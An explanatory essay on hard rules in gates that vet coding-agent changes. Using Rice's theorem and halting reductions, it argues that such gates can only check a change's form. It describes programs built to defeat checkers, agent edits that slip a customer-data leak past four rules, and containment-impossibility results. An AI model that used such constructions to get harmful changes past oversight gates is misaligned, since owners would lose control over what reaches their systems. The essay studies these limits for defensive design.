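# Why hard rules on code changes check the form of a change and not its harm

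## What a gate on code changes does, and what it can read

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a repository (a software project's files and their history) with little or no step-by-step human direction. A gate is a program outside the agent that accepts or refuses a proposed change or command before it takes effect. Repository owners install gates to prevent particular harms, such as losing a database or leaking customer data. The rules in a gate mostly concern things that a program can look up in the proposal, such as the folder that holds a file or the name of a command. Determining whether such rules can prevent the harms that prompted them requires both the theory of computation and observation of gates, repositories and agents at work.

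### From request to effect

A language model only produces text. A program around the model, called the harness, acts on that text to change files or send messages. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a request for a tool call or a final message, which ends the loop. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

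Each request is a short structured record. One of Bolin's examples contains the tool name `shell`, the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the folder to run it in. A single task can take dozens of these steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, lists six for fixing failing tests, which include running the tests, reading and editing the source files, and running the tests again. According to the guide, the agent can run any command its user can.

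A gate can sit between an agent's request and its execution, when the harness holds the full text of the proposed action and nothing has happened yet. Anthropic counts permission gating among the things a harness supplies. A gate can also sit where finished work enters the shared repository. There it receives a whole code change, meaning a set of edits to the files, and can check the edits together with the code they apply to. A third position is in front of a service that the agent tries to reach. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, built a gate of this type for an experiment. It was a filter without a language model that blocked requests to certain addresses of a mock service and logged each attempt.

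All three positions come before the effect, which matters because some effects cannot be undone. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that a user can restore the old version, but Anthropic warns that these copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. A customer record also cannot be recalled once it has reached another company's server.

### Instructions and enforced rules

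Owners can also tell the agent what they want, and many do so in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top of the repository. The census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found one or both files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. The harness puts the file's text in the prompt, where it competes with the user's request, the code and everything else the model has read.

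In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote small scripts to check individual instructions against the commits (saved sets of edits) that agents had made in real projects. Across 2,053 instructions, the average compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit where they applied and 37.3% in none. The exact percentages are unreliable because half the instructions had three or fewer commits to check, and a manual review of 94 scripts found that only 71.3% implemented their instruction faithfully. The split between instructions that were always followed and those that were never followed seems more reliable, since it persisted among instructions with at least five relevant commits.

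In that study, about a quarter of the clear, concrete instructions left nothing in the files to check. For example, the finished files do not show whether the agent followed an instruction to run the linter, a program that looks for style errors and likely mistakes. A gate that receives only the finished change cannot check such instructions either.

An enforced rule does not depend on the model's attention. In Claude Code, the harness applies the permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, text in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md affects what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. Dhuri similarly distinguishes a file, which tells an agent what the user wants, from a gate, which controls what the agent gets. The harness checks each requested call against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot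 override a broad deny rule.

A hard constraint is a rule of the gate that neither the agent nor its user can override during the work. A denial that a user wrote into their own settings is enforced but not hard, because the user can remove it mid-session. For organisations, Claude Code offers managed settings, which administrators deploy and whose permission rules no other settings, including command-line options, can override. Whether a rule is hard therefore depends on the installation, not its wording. On a machine with no managed settings, and in a session that does not run on a company login, a "mod" (an extension the user installs) can approve a call that a denial would have refused.

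Enforcement helps agents follow instructions. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts instruction files into executable checks that block a forbidden command or report a faulty edit to the agent. On 300 programming tasks from 12 repositories, compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the written instructions alone.

*ContextCov* could enforce some instructions far more firmly than others. The instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, specifies which folders may hold which kinds of code, and a check on file paths and imports can determine whether an edit complies. The same file forbids a component from using another component's storage keys merely to change that other component. Paths and imports cannot show whether an edit breaks this rule, because that depends on the code's purpose. Sharma gave such instructions to a second language model and used its judgements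 only to issue warnings, so that an uncertain judgement would not block good code. An owner can clearly write "never send customer records outside the company" in an instruction file, but it is harder to turn that sentence into a check that can block a change.

### Behaviour and text

The difficulty comes from the difference between what a program does and how its author wrote it. Here are two short programs in the language Python, each of which adds up a list of payments in whole cents:

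```python
def total(payments):
    return sum(payments)
```

```python
def total(payments):
    result = 0
    for p in payments:
        result = result + p
    return result
```

Both programs return the same answer when given the same list of whole numbers. "Returns 0 for an empty list" is true of both. This property is semantic, meaning that it depends only on what a program does when run, so any two programs with the same behaviour share it. "Contains the word `for`" is true only of the second program. A rule against loops would reject that program but allow the first.

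A longer list of forbidden words could not close the gap either, because there is always another way to write the same behaviour. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that a procedure can turn any program into infinitely many others that compute the same thing, for instance by adding parts that never run.

A rule is syntactic if a procedure that always finishes can apply it to the text, names and locations in a change without determining what the code will do. The rule against loops and a rule about file paths are both syntactic. Such rules are quick and predictable, and two people who apply one to the same change will get the same result. Requirements about harm instead concern what a program does, including the messages it sends, the files it deletes and the value it returns.

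When owners cannot check the property they care about, they check a proxy for it. This can lead to a false acceptance, which lets a harmful change through, or a false refusal, which stops a harmless one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) distinguishes these errors using two sets. The paper describes a gatekeeper that judges whole programs before they run, but the same sets work for changes. Let *P* be the set of changes that the requirement permits and *A* the set that the gate accepts. False acceptances are in *A* but not in *P*, and false refusals are in *P* but not in *A*. A gate is sound if it never accepts a forbidden change (*A* ⊆ *P*), even if it refuses some permitted ones, and exact if *A* = *P*.

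### The payments repository

Suppose a company keeps the code of its payment service in a repository where coding agents do much of the work. The owners' one requirement is that no change may send customer records outside the company. Their gate enforces four hard rules, including one about binary files and one about packages. A binary file holds data for machines, such as a compiled program or an image, instead of readable text. A package is a bundle of outside code that the project uses. A manifest lists the project's packages, and a lockfile records their exact versions.

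| Rule | What it reads | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| No edits under `deploy/` | The path of each file in the change | The live service keeps its present settings, including the outside addresses it may contact |
| No binary files | The type of each file, from its name or its first bytes | People can read whatever enters the repository |
| No command that starts a named download tool | The text of each command, compared with a list of tool names | The agent's own session exchanges nothing with outside machines |
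| No package outside an approved list | The package names in the manifest and lockfile | No outside code that the company has not examined handles customer records |

Each rule is sensible. Settings under `deploy/` can decide where a service sends its data, and a compiled program is hard to review. Download tools such as `curl` can send files as well as fetch them. An unknown package runs with the same access to customer records as the company's own code. A change that would leak data, whether deliberately or by accident, might well trigger one of the four rules.

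Still, none of the requirement's three terms, "customer records", "send" and "outside the company", appears in any rule. Each rule checks for a visible mark of a route by which records might leave. The path rule, for example, works only if all the settings that matter are under `deploy/` and the rest of the code cannot choose a destination itself. The gate does not check either condition.

False refusals are easy to find. The gate refuses an agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a comment under `deploy/`, or one that adds the company's logo, a binary file, to an invoice. The owners lose some time as a result. A false acceptance could look just as ordinary. Suppose a nightly report lists customers and their payments, and a manager asks an agent to add an outside consultant to its recipients. The edit changes one line of readable text outside `deploy/` and involves no download tool or new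 package. It passes all four rules, and the report then sends customer records outside the company every night.

To see the harm, someone has to know what the report contains and where the new address leads. Some of that information is in other files, and some may not be in any file. Even in the formal work, Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is an event fixed in advance, and he notes that it is not a model of harm. The owners of the payments repository would have to decide what counts as a customer record, and whether a hosting provider is "outside", before any program could test for the event.

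### Two claims that need separate support

The thesis to be tested is that rules like these four must be proxies for harm. It makes two claims: that no gate can determine for every change whether it is harmful, and that edits permitted by every rule can therefore add up to an effect the owners forbade. People often treat these as one claim, as if the mathematics alone showed that gates let forbidden effects through.

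The claim about decidability rests on Rice's theorem. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, that property is undecidable, which means no procedure can correctly determine whether a program has it for every program in finite time.

A variant of the nightly report shows accumulation most clearly. At first the report holds only totals. In March an agent adds the outside consultant to its recipients, which is harmless. In April another agent adds customers' names because the finance staff want them, which would also have been harmless if the report had stayed inside the company. Neither edit breaks a rule, but together they send customers' names outside the company, which the requirement forbids, even if nobody intended it. A gate that read the April edit together with the March code might have caught this, but none of the four rules takes the surrounding code as input.

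Undecidability alone does not produce this result, because it rules out only an exact gate, and an inexact gate can err by refusing too much. A gate that refuses every change accepts no harmful change and lets nothing accumulate, so it is sound but useless. Pérez-Acle gives a less drastic example, a gate that admits only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A program's text shows whether it has this form, and no program of this form can do anything forbidden. He explicitly does not claim that gatekeeping is hopeless or that deployed agents fail.

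The four rules can miss harm even where it can be checked. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that harm, understood as a forbidden action somewhere in a program's run, is undecidable in general. It also points out that whether a program performs the action within a given number of steps is decidable, because the program can be run for that many steps and observed. If the nightly report always finished within a known number of steps, a trial run on realistic data could show whether names went to an outside address. The four rules would still have accepted both edits, because none of them runs any code.

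Undecidability means that no exact test exists for all changes, so the owners can't replace their proxies with one. Any gate that always reaches a verdict on arbitrary code will therefore accept some harmful changes or reject some harmless ones, unless the owners restrict the code it has to judge or stop the effect itself, as a sandbox does when it blocks a program's network connections. The particular rules and the code behind them determine how many of the errors are false acceptances and whether permitted edits can in practice combine into a leak.

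## The proof that no gate can decide harm for every change

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A short construction uses this older result to show that no gate can determine, for every change, whether it is harmful.

### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops running. Both versions of `total` halt on every list of payments, because the list has an end. A program that repeats a step until some condition holds may run forever, and reading it does not always reveal whether it will. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and an input, whether the program halts on that input. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure solves it correctly for every program and input.

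The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. Suppose a programmer has written a function `halts(program, data)` that always finishes and always returns the right answer. The programmer could then write this:

```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

The function `contrary` takes the text of a program and calls `halts` to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If `halts` returns true, `contrary` loops forever, and if `halts` returns false, `contrary` stops. When `contrary` runs on its own text, `halts` has to report whether `contrary` itself stops. Either answer is wrong, because `contrary` then does the opposite. The assumed function `halts` therefore cannot exist.

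Running a program that halts will eventually show that it halts, but if a program is still running after a year, it might halt later or never. Pérez-Acle calls a set confirmable if some procedure eventually returns "yes" for every member and never does so for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The cases in which a program halts are confirmable, but those in which it never halts are not. If they were, one could alternate steps of the two confirming procedures until one returned "yes". One of them always would, and that would solve the halting problem.

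### From halting to a forbidden action

The payments company requires that no change send customer records outside. To make the decision as easy as possible, suppose that everyone agrees on what counts as a customer record and which addresses are outside. The gate receives the whole repository along with each change and can run for any length of time, provided it finishes. Suppose also that the gate is exact, meaning that it refuses a change if and only if the changed code would at some point send a record outside. The code already in the repository never sends a record outside.

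Take any program *M* and any input *w*. The following steps would reveal whether *M* halts on *w*:

1. Fill in a template for a change to the nightly report. The added code simulates *M* on *w*, which means that it works through *M*'s steps in memory without sending or saving anything. If the simulation comes to an end, the next line sends one customer record to an outside address.
2. Submit the change to the gate without running it.
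3. Read the verdict. If *M* halts on *w*, the simulation ends and the record goes out, so an exact gate refuses the change. If *M* never halts, the report never reaches the line that sends the record, so an exact gate accepts the change.

A refusal therefore means that *M* halts, and an acceptance means that it does not. Filling in the template is clerical work that a program can do for every *M* and *w*, and the gate always finishes. Together they would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, the exact gate cannot exist. (A report that hangs all night would annoy the finance staff, but the requirement concerns only customer records.)

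This kind of argument is called a reduction, because it reduces a question already known to be unanswerable to the question at hand. It applies whether the gate compares file names, traces the flow of data through the code, or asks a second language model to judge the change. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a report by Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long, shows that letting the gate make random choices does not help either. If the agent can produce any text and the forbidden outputs form an undecidable set, every such gate errs on some output with a probability of at least one half.

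Under the same assumptions, the report proves that every gate errs on infinitely many outputs, so owners cannot remove all the errors by correcting them as they are found. If a gate erred on only finitely many outputs, its owners could store those outputs in a table with the right verdicts and have the gate check the table first. The result would be an exact gate, which cannot exist. The theorem gives no error rate, so a gate might still err very rarely on the changes that people and agents actually submit.

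The proof assumes that changes can contain general-purpose code and that this code can run for any length of time. A time limit makes the question decidable but involves a tradeoff.

### A change whose harm depends on an open conjecture

The program *M* in the reduction can be any program at all, which makes the argument general but hard to picture. Pérez-Acle gives a concrete case built on Goldbach's conjecture, according to which every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two prime numbers. For example, 10 is 3 + 7 and 28 is 5 + 23. No one has proved the conjecture, and no one has found a counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. In Python, his program would look roughly like this:

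```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
forbidden_action()
```

The helper function `is_sum_of_two_primes` only has to try the primes smaller than `n`, so it always finishes. The loop moves on to the next even number whenever the current one passes the test, so the program reaches its last line only if some even number fails. The change is therefore harmful if and only if the conjecture is false, and a programmer can understand every line of it without knowing whether to approve it.

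Pérez-Acle ran a version of the Goldbach program under a test that runs a program for a fixed number of steps and permits it if nothing forbidden happens. The test permitted the program at every limit from ten steps to a million, and the longest run checked every even number up to 2,000,004. As a control, he wrote a similar program around a false conjecture, that every square is below one million. The test caught that program at step 1,001, so it could detect a delayed violation, but only one that occurred before the limit.

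A human reviewer would probably refuse the Goldbach change anyway, since no honest programmer hides a forbidden action behind a number puzzle. The refusal would be sensible, but it would be based on how the change looks. If the conjecture is true, the forbidden action would never run.

The example illustrates the difficulty but does not prove undecidability. This one change has a right verdict, even if no one knows it, and either a gate that always accepts or a gate that always refuses would give it. Undecidability means that no single procedure gives the right verdict for every change the template can produce.

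### Rice's theorem

The reduction covers one forbidden action, but Henry Gordon Rice had already shown that the same obstacle applies to almost any question about what programs do. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied sets of whole numbers that a program can list, even if it never finishes. He proved that for any property that some of these sets have and others lack, such as containing the number 7 or being infinite, no general method can determine from the program that lists a set whether the set has the property.

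Textbooks now usually state the theorem for the functions that programs compute. *Pandora's Toolbox* gives it in this form. Let *C* be a class of programs such that whenever two programs compute the same function, either both are in *C* or neither is. Then *C* is decidable only if it contains no programs or all of them. The theorem therefore applies to properties that are semantic, meaning that they depend only on the function a program computes, and non-trivial, meaning that some programs have them and some do not.

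The theorem requires both conditions. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, however complicated the program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether the description of a machine has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. A trivial property can be decided without examining the program, since the answer is the same for every program. The theorem excludes only a method that works for all functions, and Rice pointed out that special methods will exist for particular ones.

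Rice found the same impossibility when every listing program returns a result for every input, so programs that run forever are not its only source. He extended the result to programs in which each loop has a limit set before it starts. Suppose, for example, that the payment service handles requests numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For request *n*, it simulates *M* for *n* steps and sends a record outside if *M* has halted by then. Every request finishes, but whether any request will ever leak a record depends on whether *M* halts, so no procedure can answer that question for every *M*.

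### A version for actions

Rice's theorem in its usual form does not apply to the payments company's case, because it concerns the function a program computes and the company cares about the program's actions. Suppose one program sends a customer record to an outside address and then loops forever, and another loops forever without sending anything. Neither ever returns a result, so both compute the same function, the one with no value for any input. Only the first leaks a record, so "sends a record outside" is not a property of the computed function.

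*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* closes this gap by redefining behaviour in terms of a fixed list of possible actions, such as calls to the operating system or symbols written to a file. A program's trace on an input is the sequence of these actions it performs, whether or not it ever stops, and its behaviour consists of its traces on all inputs. A class of programs is behavioural if any two programs with the same behaviour are either both in it or both outside it. The paper proves that every behavioural class is undecidable unless it contains no programs or all of them.

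The proof follows Rice's and generalises the reduction above. Let *B* be a behavioural class with some programs inside it and some outside. The silent programs, which never perform any action, all behave the same way, so *B* contains all of them or none. Suppose it contains none, and pick any program *q* in *B*. For each *M* and *w*, write a program that simulates *M* on *w* without performing any action and, if the simulation ends, does exactly what *q* does. If *M* halts on *w*, the new program behaves like *q*, so it belongs to *B*. If *M* does not halt, the new program is silent, so it does not belong to *B*. Deciding membership in *B* would therefore decide halting. If *B* contains the silent programs instead, the same argument works with *q* chosen from outside *B*.

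The new program must perform no actions while it simulates *M*. Otherwise its trace would differ from that of *q*, and membership in *B* would no longer correspond to whether *M* halts.

The theorem applies to a code change if we treat the changed repository as the program. The behaviour of the change is then whatever the repository's code does after the change. A change that can add general-purpose code can give the repository any behaviour required for the proof.

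Pérez-Acle reaches a similar result with a different list of visible events: performing the forbidden operation, publishing a value and returning an answer. Both works are preprints from November 2026, and both present their theorems as developments of classical ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* describes several of its results as close to known ones. The conclusion does not depend on either preprint, because the action version can be proved in a paragraph using only the halting problem.

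### Same behaviour, different verdicts

The theorem rules out a gate that gets every verdict right, so any gate an owner can use will fail to give the right verdict on at least one change.

Let *A* be the set of changes that a gate accepts. *A* is decidable because the gate always finishes, so running it on a change determines whether that change is in *A*. Suppose the gate accepts at least one change and refuses at least one other, as any useful gate does. If its verdicts depended only on behaviour, *A* would be a behavioural class with some changes inside it and some outside, and the action version of Rice's theorem would make it undecidable. Since *A* is decidable, the verdicts must depend on something besides behaviour, so there are two changes with the same behaviour such that the gate accepts one and refuses the other.

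The two changes must differ in something other than behaviour, such as a file's location, a function's name, the length of the text or the way the author arranged the steps. In this sense every useful gate checks the form of a change. Rice concluded more broadly that no general method can extract any information about a set from the program that lists it. A method that always answers, and whose answers depend only on the set, must give the same answer for every program.

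The corollary also applies to a gate that runs the code before reaching a verdict. Such a gate has to stop the run at some point. Suppose it runs each change for a thousand steps and refuses any that performs the forbidden action in that time. If a copy of a refused program idles for a thousand steps first, it performs the same actions, but the gate accepts it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* does not count speed as part of a program's behaviour, so this gate too gives different verdicts on changes that behave the same way.

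The corollary guarantees only that some pair of changes has the same behaviour and different verdicts, and both changes may be harmless. The payments gate, for example, refuses a spelling correction in a comment under `deploy/` but accepts one in a comment elsewhere, and neither affects what the service does. A sound gate has such pairs too. Pérez-Acle's gate for two-instruction programs accepts a program that loads 5 and returns it, but refuses a longer program that adds 2 and 3 and returns the sum.

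Showing that a particular gate accepts harmful changes requires a further premise about that gate. *Pandora's Toolbox* gives the simple case of a gate that refuses only the programs on a finite list. Every program has infinitely many equivalents, so such a gate lets some dangerous ones through. The four rules of the payments gate are not a finite list of programs, since the path rule alone refuses endless different edits under `deploy/`. Whether these rules let a leak through depends on what they read and what the surrounding code does. The nightly report with its new outside recipient is evidence that they do, which no theorem about gates in general could have supplied.

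### What running the code can establish

If no gate can predict every violation from the text of the code, owners might run the code to look for evidence. To examine what such evidence can achieve, Pérez-Acle supposes that each verdict must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A number of steps can certify that a program takes a forbidden action, because anyone who runs the program for that many steps will see the action happen.

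Compliance has no such certificate in general. A program that has sent nothing outside after a million steps may do so on the next one. Some programs can be proved compliant, such as those with no instruction that can send anything. But a scheme that eventually certified every compliant program, and never a violating one, would also certify every program that simulates a non-halting *M* before taking a forbidden action. It would thereby confirm that *M* never halts, which no procedure can do for every non-halting program.

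For a prohibition, then, one side is confirmable and the other is not. Pérez-Acle proves that for confidentiality neither side is. His definition involves a secret with two possible values, 0 and 1. In the payments repository, this could be whether a certain customer has missed a payment. A program keeps the secret if everything it publishes is the same for both values. He uses a different program to rule out each kind of certificate:

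- One program simulates *M* and publishes the secret if the simulation ends. It keeps the secret exactly when *M* never halts, so a method of confirming every case of confidentiality would also confirm non-halting.
- Another program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it simulates *M* first and publishes 0 only when the simulation ends. If *M* halts, readers see a 0 in both cases and learn nothing. If *M* never halts, they see a 0 in one case and nothing in the other, so the program leaks the secret. A method of confirming every leak would therefore confirm non-halting as well.

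Watching the program that waits before publishing 0 is not enough to tell whether the secret has leaked, because someone who has seen no output after an hour cannot know whether the 0 is late or will never come. Pérez-Acle's result assumes a reader who sees only the published values and their order, without a clock or any sign that a run has ended. The classification can change under different assumptions about the reader. He also proves the same two-sided failure for the requirement that every request eventually receive an answer. An unanswered request may need more time, and answering one request doesn't show that the others will be answered.

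The company's requirement can fall on either side of this divide, depending on how the owners read it. If "send customer records outside" names an event, such as transmitting a row of the customer table to an outside address, a test run can prove a violation. If it means that nothing published outside may depend on the records' contents, it is a confidentiality requirement, and some leaks can't be confirmed by any number of test runs. This second reading is also much stricter. Even the nightly report's totals would violate it, because they change when a customer's payments change.

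Pérez-Acle traces part of this pattern to the silent program. If some programs meet a requirement about visible behaviour and others break it, the silent program must either comply or violate it. Evidence cannot fully confirm that a program falls on the same side as the silent one, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act. The silent program complies with "Never send a record", so evidence cannot fully establish compliance with that rule.

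However, the ability to confirm a violation is of limited use to a gate. Confirmation takes a finite number of steps, but there is no way to know in advance how many. A gate that must decide before the change takes effect cannot wait indefinitely for confirmation that may never come.

### Earlier proofs about access, viruses and containment

In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman applied this kind of argument to computer security. They studied systems in which fixed rules let users create files and pass on access rights, and proved that no procedure can determine, for every such system, whether a given right can ever leak to someone who did not have it. Their result is relevant to permitted edits that accumulate, because the rules allow each step that leads to such a leak.

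Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied a self-referential argument to virus detection. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by adding a possibly altered copy of itself to them. Suppose a procedure *D* correctly identifies viruses from their text. Cohen described a program that runs *D* on itself and infects other programs only if *D* classifies it as harmless. *D* is wrong about this program either way, because the program spreads if *D* classifies it as harmless and infects nothing if *D* classifies it as a virus. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded more broadly that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

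*Pandora's Toolbox* applies the same device to AI agents. For any algorithm that always finishes and predicts whether an agent is safe, the paper constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on its own description. The agent then requests a dangerous program if the prediction is "safe" and a harmless one otherwise, so the algorithm is always wrong about that agent.

The contradiction requires only that a program consulting the gate exists as a possible text. It holds even if a coding agent has no copy of the gate and so could not write the program. The halting reduction does not need such a program, because the changes it produces contain no reference to the gate.

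Cohen also saw that behaviour does not divide neatly into legitimate and illegitimate. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that machines can run, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself, yet nobody would want to ban it. He concluded that defenders were left with "defining potentially illegitimate use in a decidable and easily computable way", and that they might have to accept a definition that flags many harmless programs and misses some viruses. Such a definition is a proxy for harm, and these two kinds of error are its false refusals and false acceptances.

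Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the argument to artificial intelligence in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They reduced the halting problem to the question of whether a machine will harm humans, using a program that does something harmful only after a simulated computation halts. Pérez-Acle borrows their construction for the forbidden action, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* credits them with the reduction behind its own result on harmful programs. The reduction works for any system that can submit general-purpose code, including a coding agent with a routine task, and doesn't require superintelligence.

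### The objection that harm has no definition

A sceptic may accept the proof and still deny that it applies to harm. Whether a change does harm depends on who receives the data, what they do with it and whose interests count. No one has defined all this in a way that a theorem could start from.

*Pandora's Toolbox* concedes that danger is partly subjective. Alice may call a program safe if it damages Bob and spares her, and both may approve a program that harms Eve without their noticing. The paper therefore leaves danger undefined and assumes only that at least one program counts as dangerous. Any program that computes the same function then counts as dangerous too. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can identify all the programs in that set and no others. The reduction for the payments company similarly fixes one action that the owners forbid. People who disagree about harm in general can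 still agree that this action is forbidden, and that is enough to rule out an exact gate for it.

A broader notion of harm would not make the gate's task easier. If, in given circumstances, harm depends on what the code does, and some behaviours are harmful while others are not, the action version of Rice's theorem applies wherever the boundary between them lies. People may disagree about the boundary, but each precise way of drawing it gives an undecidable question. If no one has drawn it, the disputed cases have no correct verdict.

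The theorem does not apply if harm is defined by the text of the change. The owners could define a change as harmful if it edits a file under `deploy/`, and their gate would then detect harm perfectly. But they adopted the path rule because they were worried about where the service sends its data, and redefining harm would not address that worry.

Some of the difficulty the sceptic has in mind is missing information, such as where the nightly report's new address leads. Pérez-Acle deliberately excludes this problem from his model. The gatekeeper knows exactly what is forbidden, can read all the code and has unlimited time, so the only obstacle left is computation. Real owners face both obstacles. With a list of the company's own addresses, their gate could identify the new recipient as an outsider, but the list would not be enough to determine, for every possible change, whether the code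 will ever send that recipient a customer record.

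## What a gate can still guarantee

No gate can classify every change correctly, but a gate can be sound, meaning that it never accepts a harmful change. It must accept only changes of a form that a program can recognise and that people have shown to be harmless, and refuse the rest.

A very small gate of this kind for the payments repository would accept only edits to comments. It would delete the comments from the old and new versions of each file and accept the change if the remaining text was identical. This comparison always finishes. If the service sent no customer records outside before the change, it sends none afterwards, as long as no program reads the comments.

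A sound gate also stops harm from accumulating. Suppose the gate checks the whole repository as it would be after each change, and accepts the change only if that code never sends a customer record outside. A repository that starts out harmless then stays harmless after any number of accepted changes. In the nightly report example, such a gate would have rejected either the March edit that added the outside consultant or the April edit that added customers' names. The argument fails for a gate that checks each edit on its own. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* analyses outputs one at a time and does not cover attacks that combine several permitted outputs.

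### Between obligation and permission

A gate that accepts only edits to comments would be of little use to the company. To describe how much more a gate can promise, Pérez-Acle adds a third set to *A*, the changes that the gate accepts, and *P*, the harmless changes. The set *O* contains the changes that the owners oblige the gate to accept, such as corrections to comments and to the wording of invoices. The gate meets its obligations and accepts nothing forbidden if

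*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The gate may accept or refuse any change that is in *P* but not in *O*. Pérez-Acle proves that a gate that always finishes can satisfy the condition if and only if some decidable set *A* lies between *O* and *P*. Given such a set, the gate decides whether a change is in *A* and accepts it if so. Conversely, the changes that an always-finishing gate accepts form a decidable set, because running the gate decides membership.

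Whether a gate can exist therefore depends on which changes the owners require it to accept. If they require it to accept every harmless change, then *O* = *P*, so *A* must equal *P*, and undecidability rules the gate out. Making some harmless changes optional does not necessarily help. Suppose submitters can mark any change as urgent, and the gate must accept harmless changes marked urgent but may reject other harmless ones. Anyone could then find out whether a change is harmless by marking it urgent and submitting it, so this gate cannot exist either. The owners have to limit their requirement to changes within some recognisable harmless set.

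A gate that may leave a change pending forever is slightly less constrained, because *A* then only has to be confirmable. It still cannot accept every harmless change without also accepting harmful ones, because no procedure can confirm all the programs that never take a forbidden action.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) had already settled the case in which *O* = *P*. It studied static analysis, which always accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and counted simulating the program for a limited time as static analysis. The policies it can enforce exactly are the decidable ones, which follows directly from the paper's definitions. For example, whether a program stops within 100 steps is decidable, but whether it eventually stops is not.

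Static analysis can still prevent violations of an undecidable policy by enforcing a stricter, decidable one. For example, a gate can enforce the policy that every program must eventually stop by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, though it will also reject a program that stops after 101. Hamlen and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. A gate that uses this kind of proxy may reject allowed changes, but it never accepts a forbidden one.

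### What soundness costs

If the agent can produce any text and the requirement is undecidable, every gate errs on infinitely many outputs. A sound gate errs only by refusing, so it refuses infinitely many harmless outputs, as *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves. One of the refused programs is easy to write down:

```python
def act_if_accepted():
    if gate_accepts(own_text):
        forbidden_action()
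```

A program can run the gate on its own text and take the forbidden action if the gate accepts. A sound gate must refuse this program, because the program would take the action if accepted. Once refused, the program does nothing, so the gate has refused a harmless program. Pérez-Acle built programs like this for four sound checkers, including one that certifies any program whose text does not contain the forbidden operation. None of the checkers certified the program built for it, and none of the programs took the forbidden action within 100,000 steps. Each program was only 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker.

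The payments company could accept that refusal, since nobody there needs such a program. False refusals can also be rare. For any probability distribution over the changes that people might submit, some finite set of changes accounts for more than 99% of the probability. A gate that accepts the harmless changes in that set and refuses everything else is sound, and it wrongly refuses less than 1% of the time. But *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* also points out that no single procedure can build such a gate from every finite set, so someone still has to find out which of the changes are harmless.

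Pérez-Acle measured how many permitted machines a crude safe list would refuse, using machines small enough to compare its decisions with exact answers. He generated every machine with three, four and five states and used the simplest list he could, which accepted a machine only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. The list never accepted a forbidden machine. It accepted 71.9% of the permitted machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The machines it wrongly refused contained the forbidden action in a state they never reached. For confidentiality, he used a list that accepted only machines that publish nothing, and the share of permitted machines it accepted fell from 35.3% with three states to 10.9% with five.

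A standard procedure can classify every machine correctly by tracing which states it reaches, so these losses are not due to undecidability. Pérez-Acle presents the figures only as a measure of what is lost by using a crude list. The figures suggest that owners who find a sound gate too strict can often gain more by improving the analysis than by giving up soundness.

Refusing a change can also do harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* warns that a cautious gate may block the fix for a danger. If the payments service already had a leak, the gate that accepts only edits to comments would block the repair.

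### Finite computers and time limits

The proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. After 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself, so watching it for that long would show whether it ever takes a forbidden action. But 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters of text, have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, so the method works only in principle.

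A time limit is more practical. If the company's servers stop the nightly report after *T* steps, the gate can reach the right verdict by running the report for that long on the same data. Pérez-Acle proves that no faster gate can read the code and reach the right verdict for every program without the full run.

His proof uses the program `act_if_accepted` with the limit added. The program runs the gate on its own text and the number *T*, and takes the forbidden action if the gate accepts. If the gate accepts well before the limit, the program has time to act, so the gate has accepted a harmful program. If the gate refuses, the program does nothing, so the gate has refused a harmless one. The gate can be right only if it accepts so late that the program runs out of time to act and is therefore harmless.

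An always-correct gate must therefore run for about *T* steps on this program. On a standard model of a computer, the exact bound is a fixed fraction of *T*, because running one program inside another takes extra work. Since the limit *T* appears in the program only as a number, making it ten times larger adds just one digit to the program but makes the gate's work about ten times longer.

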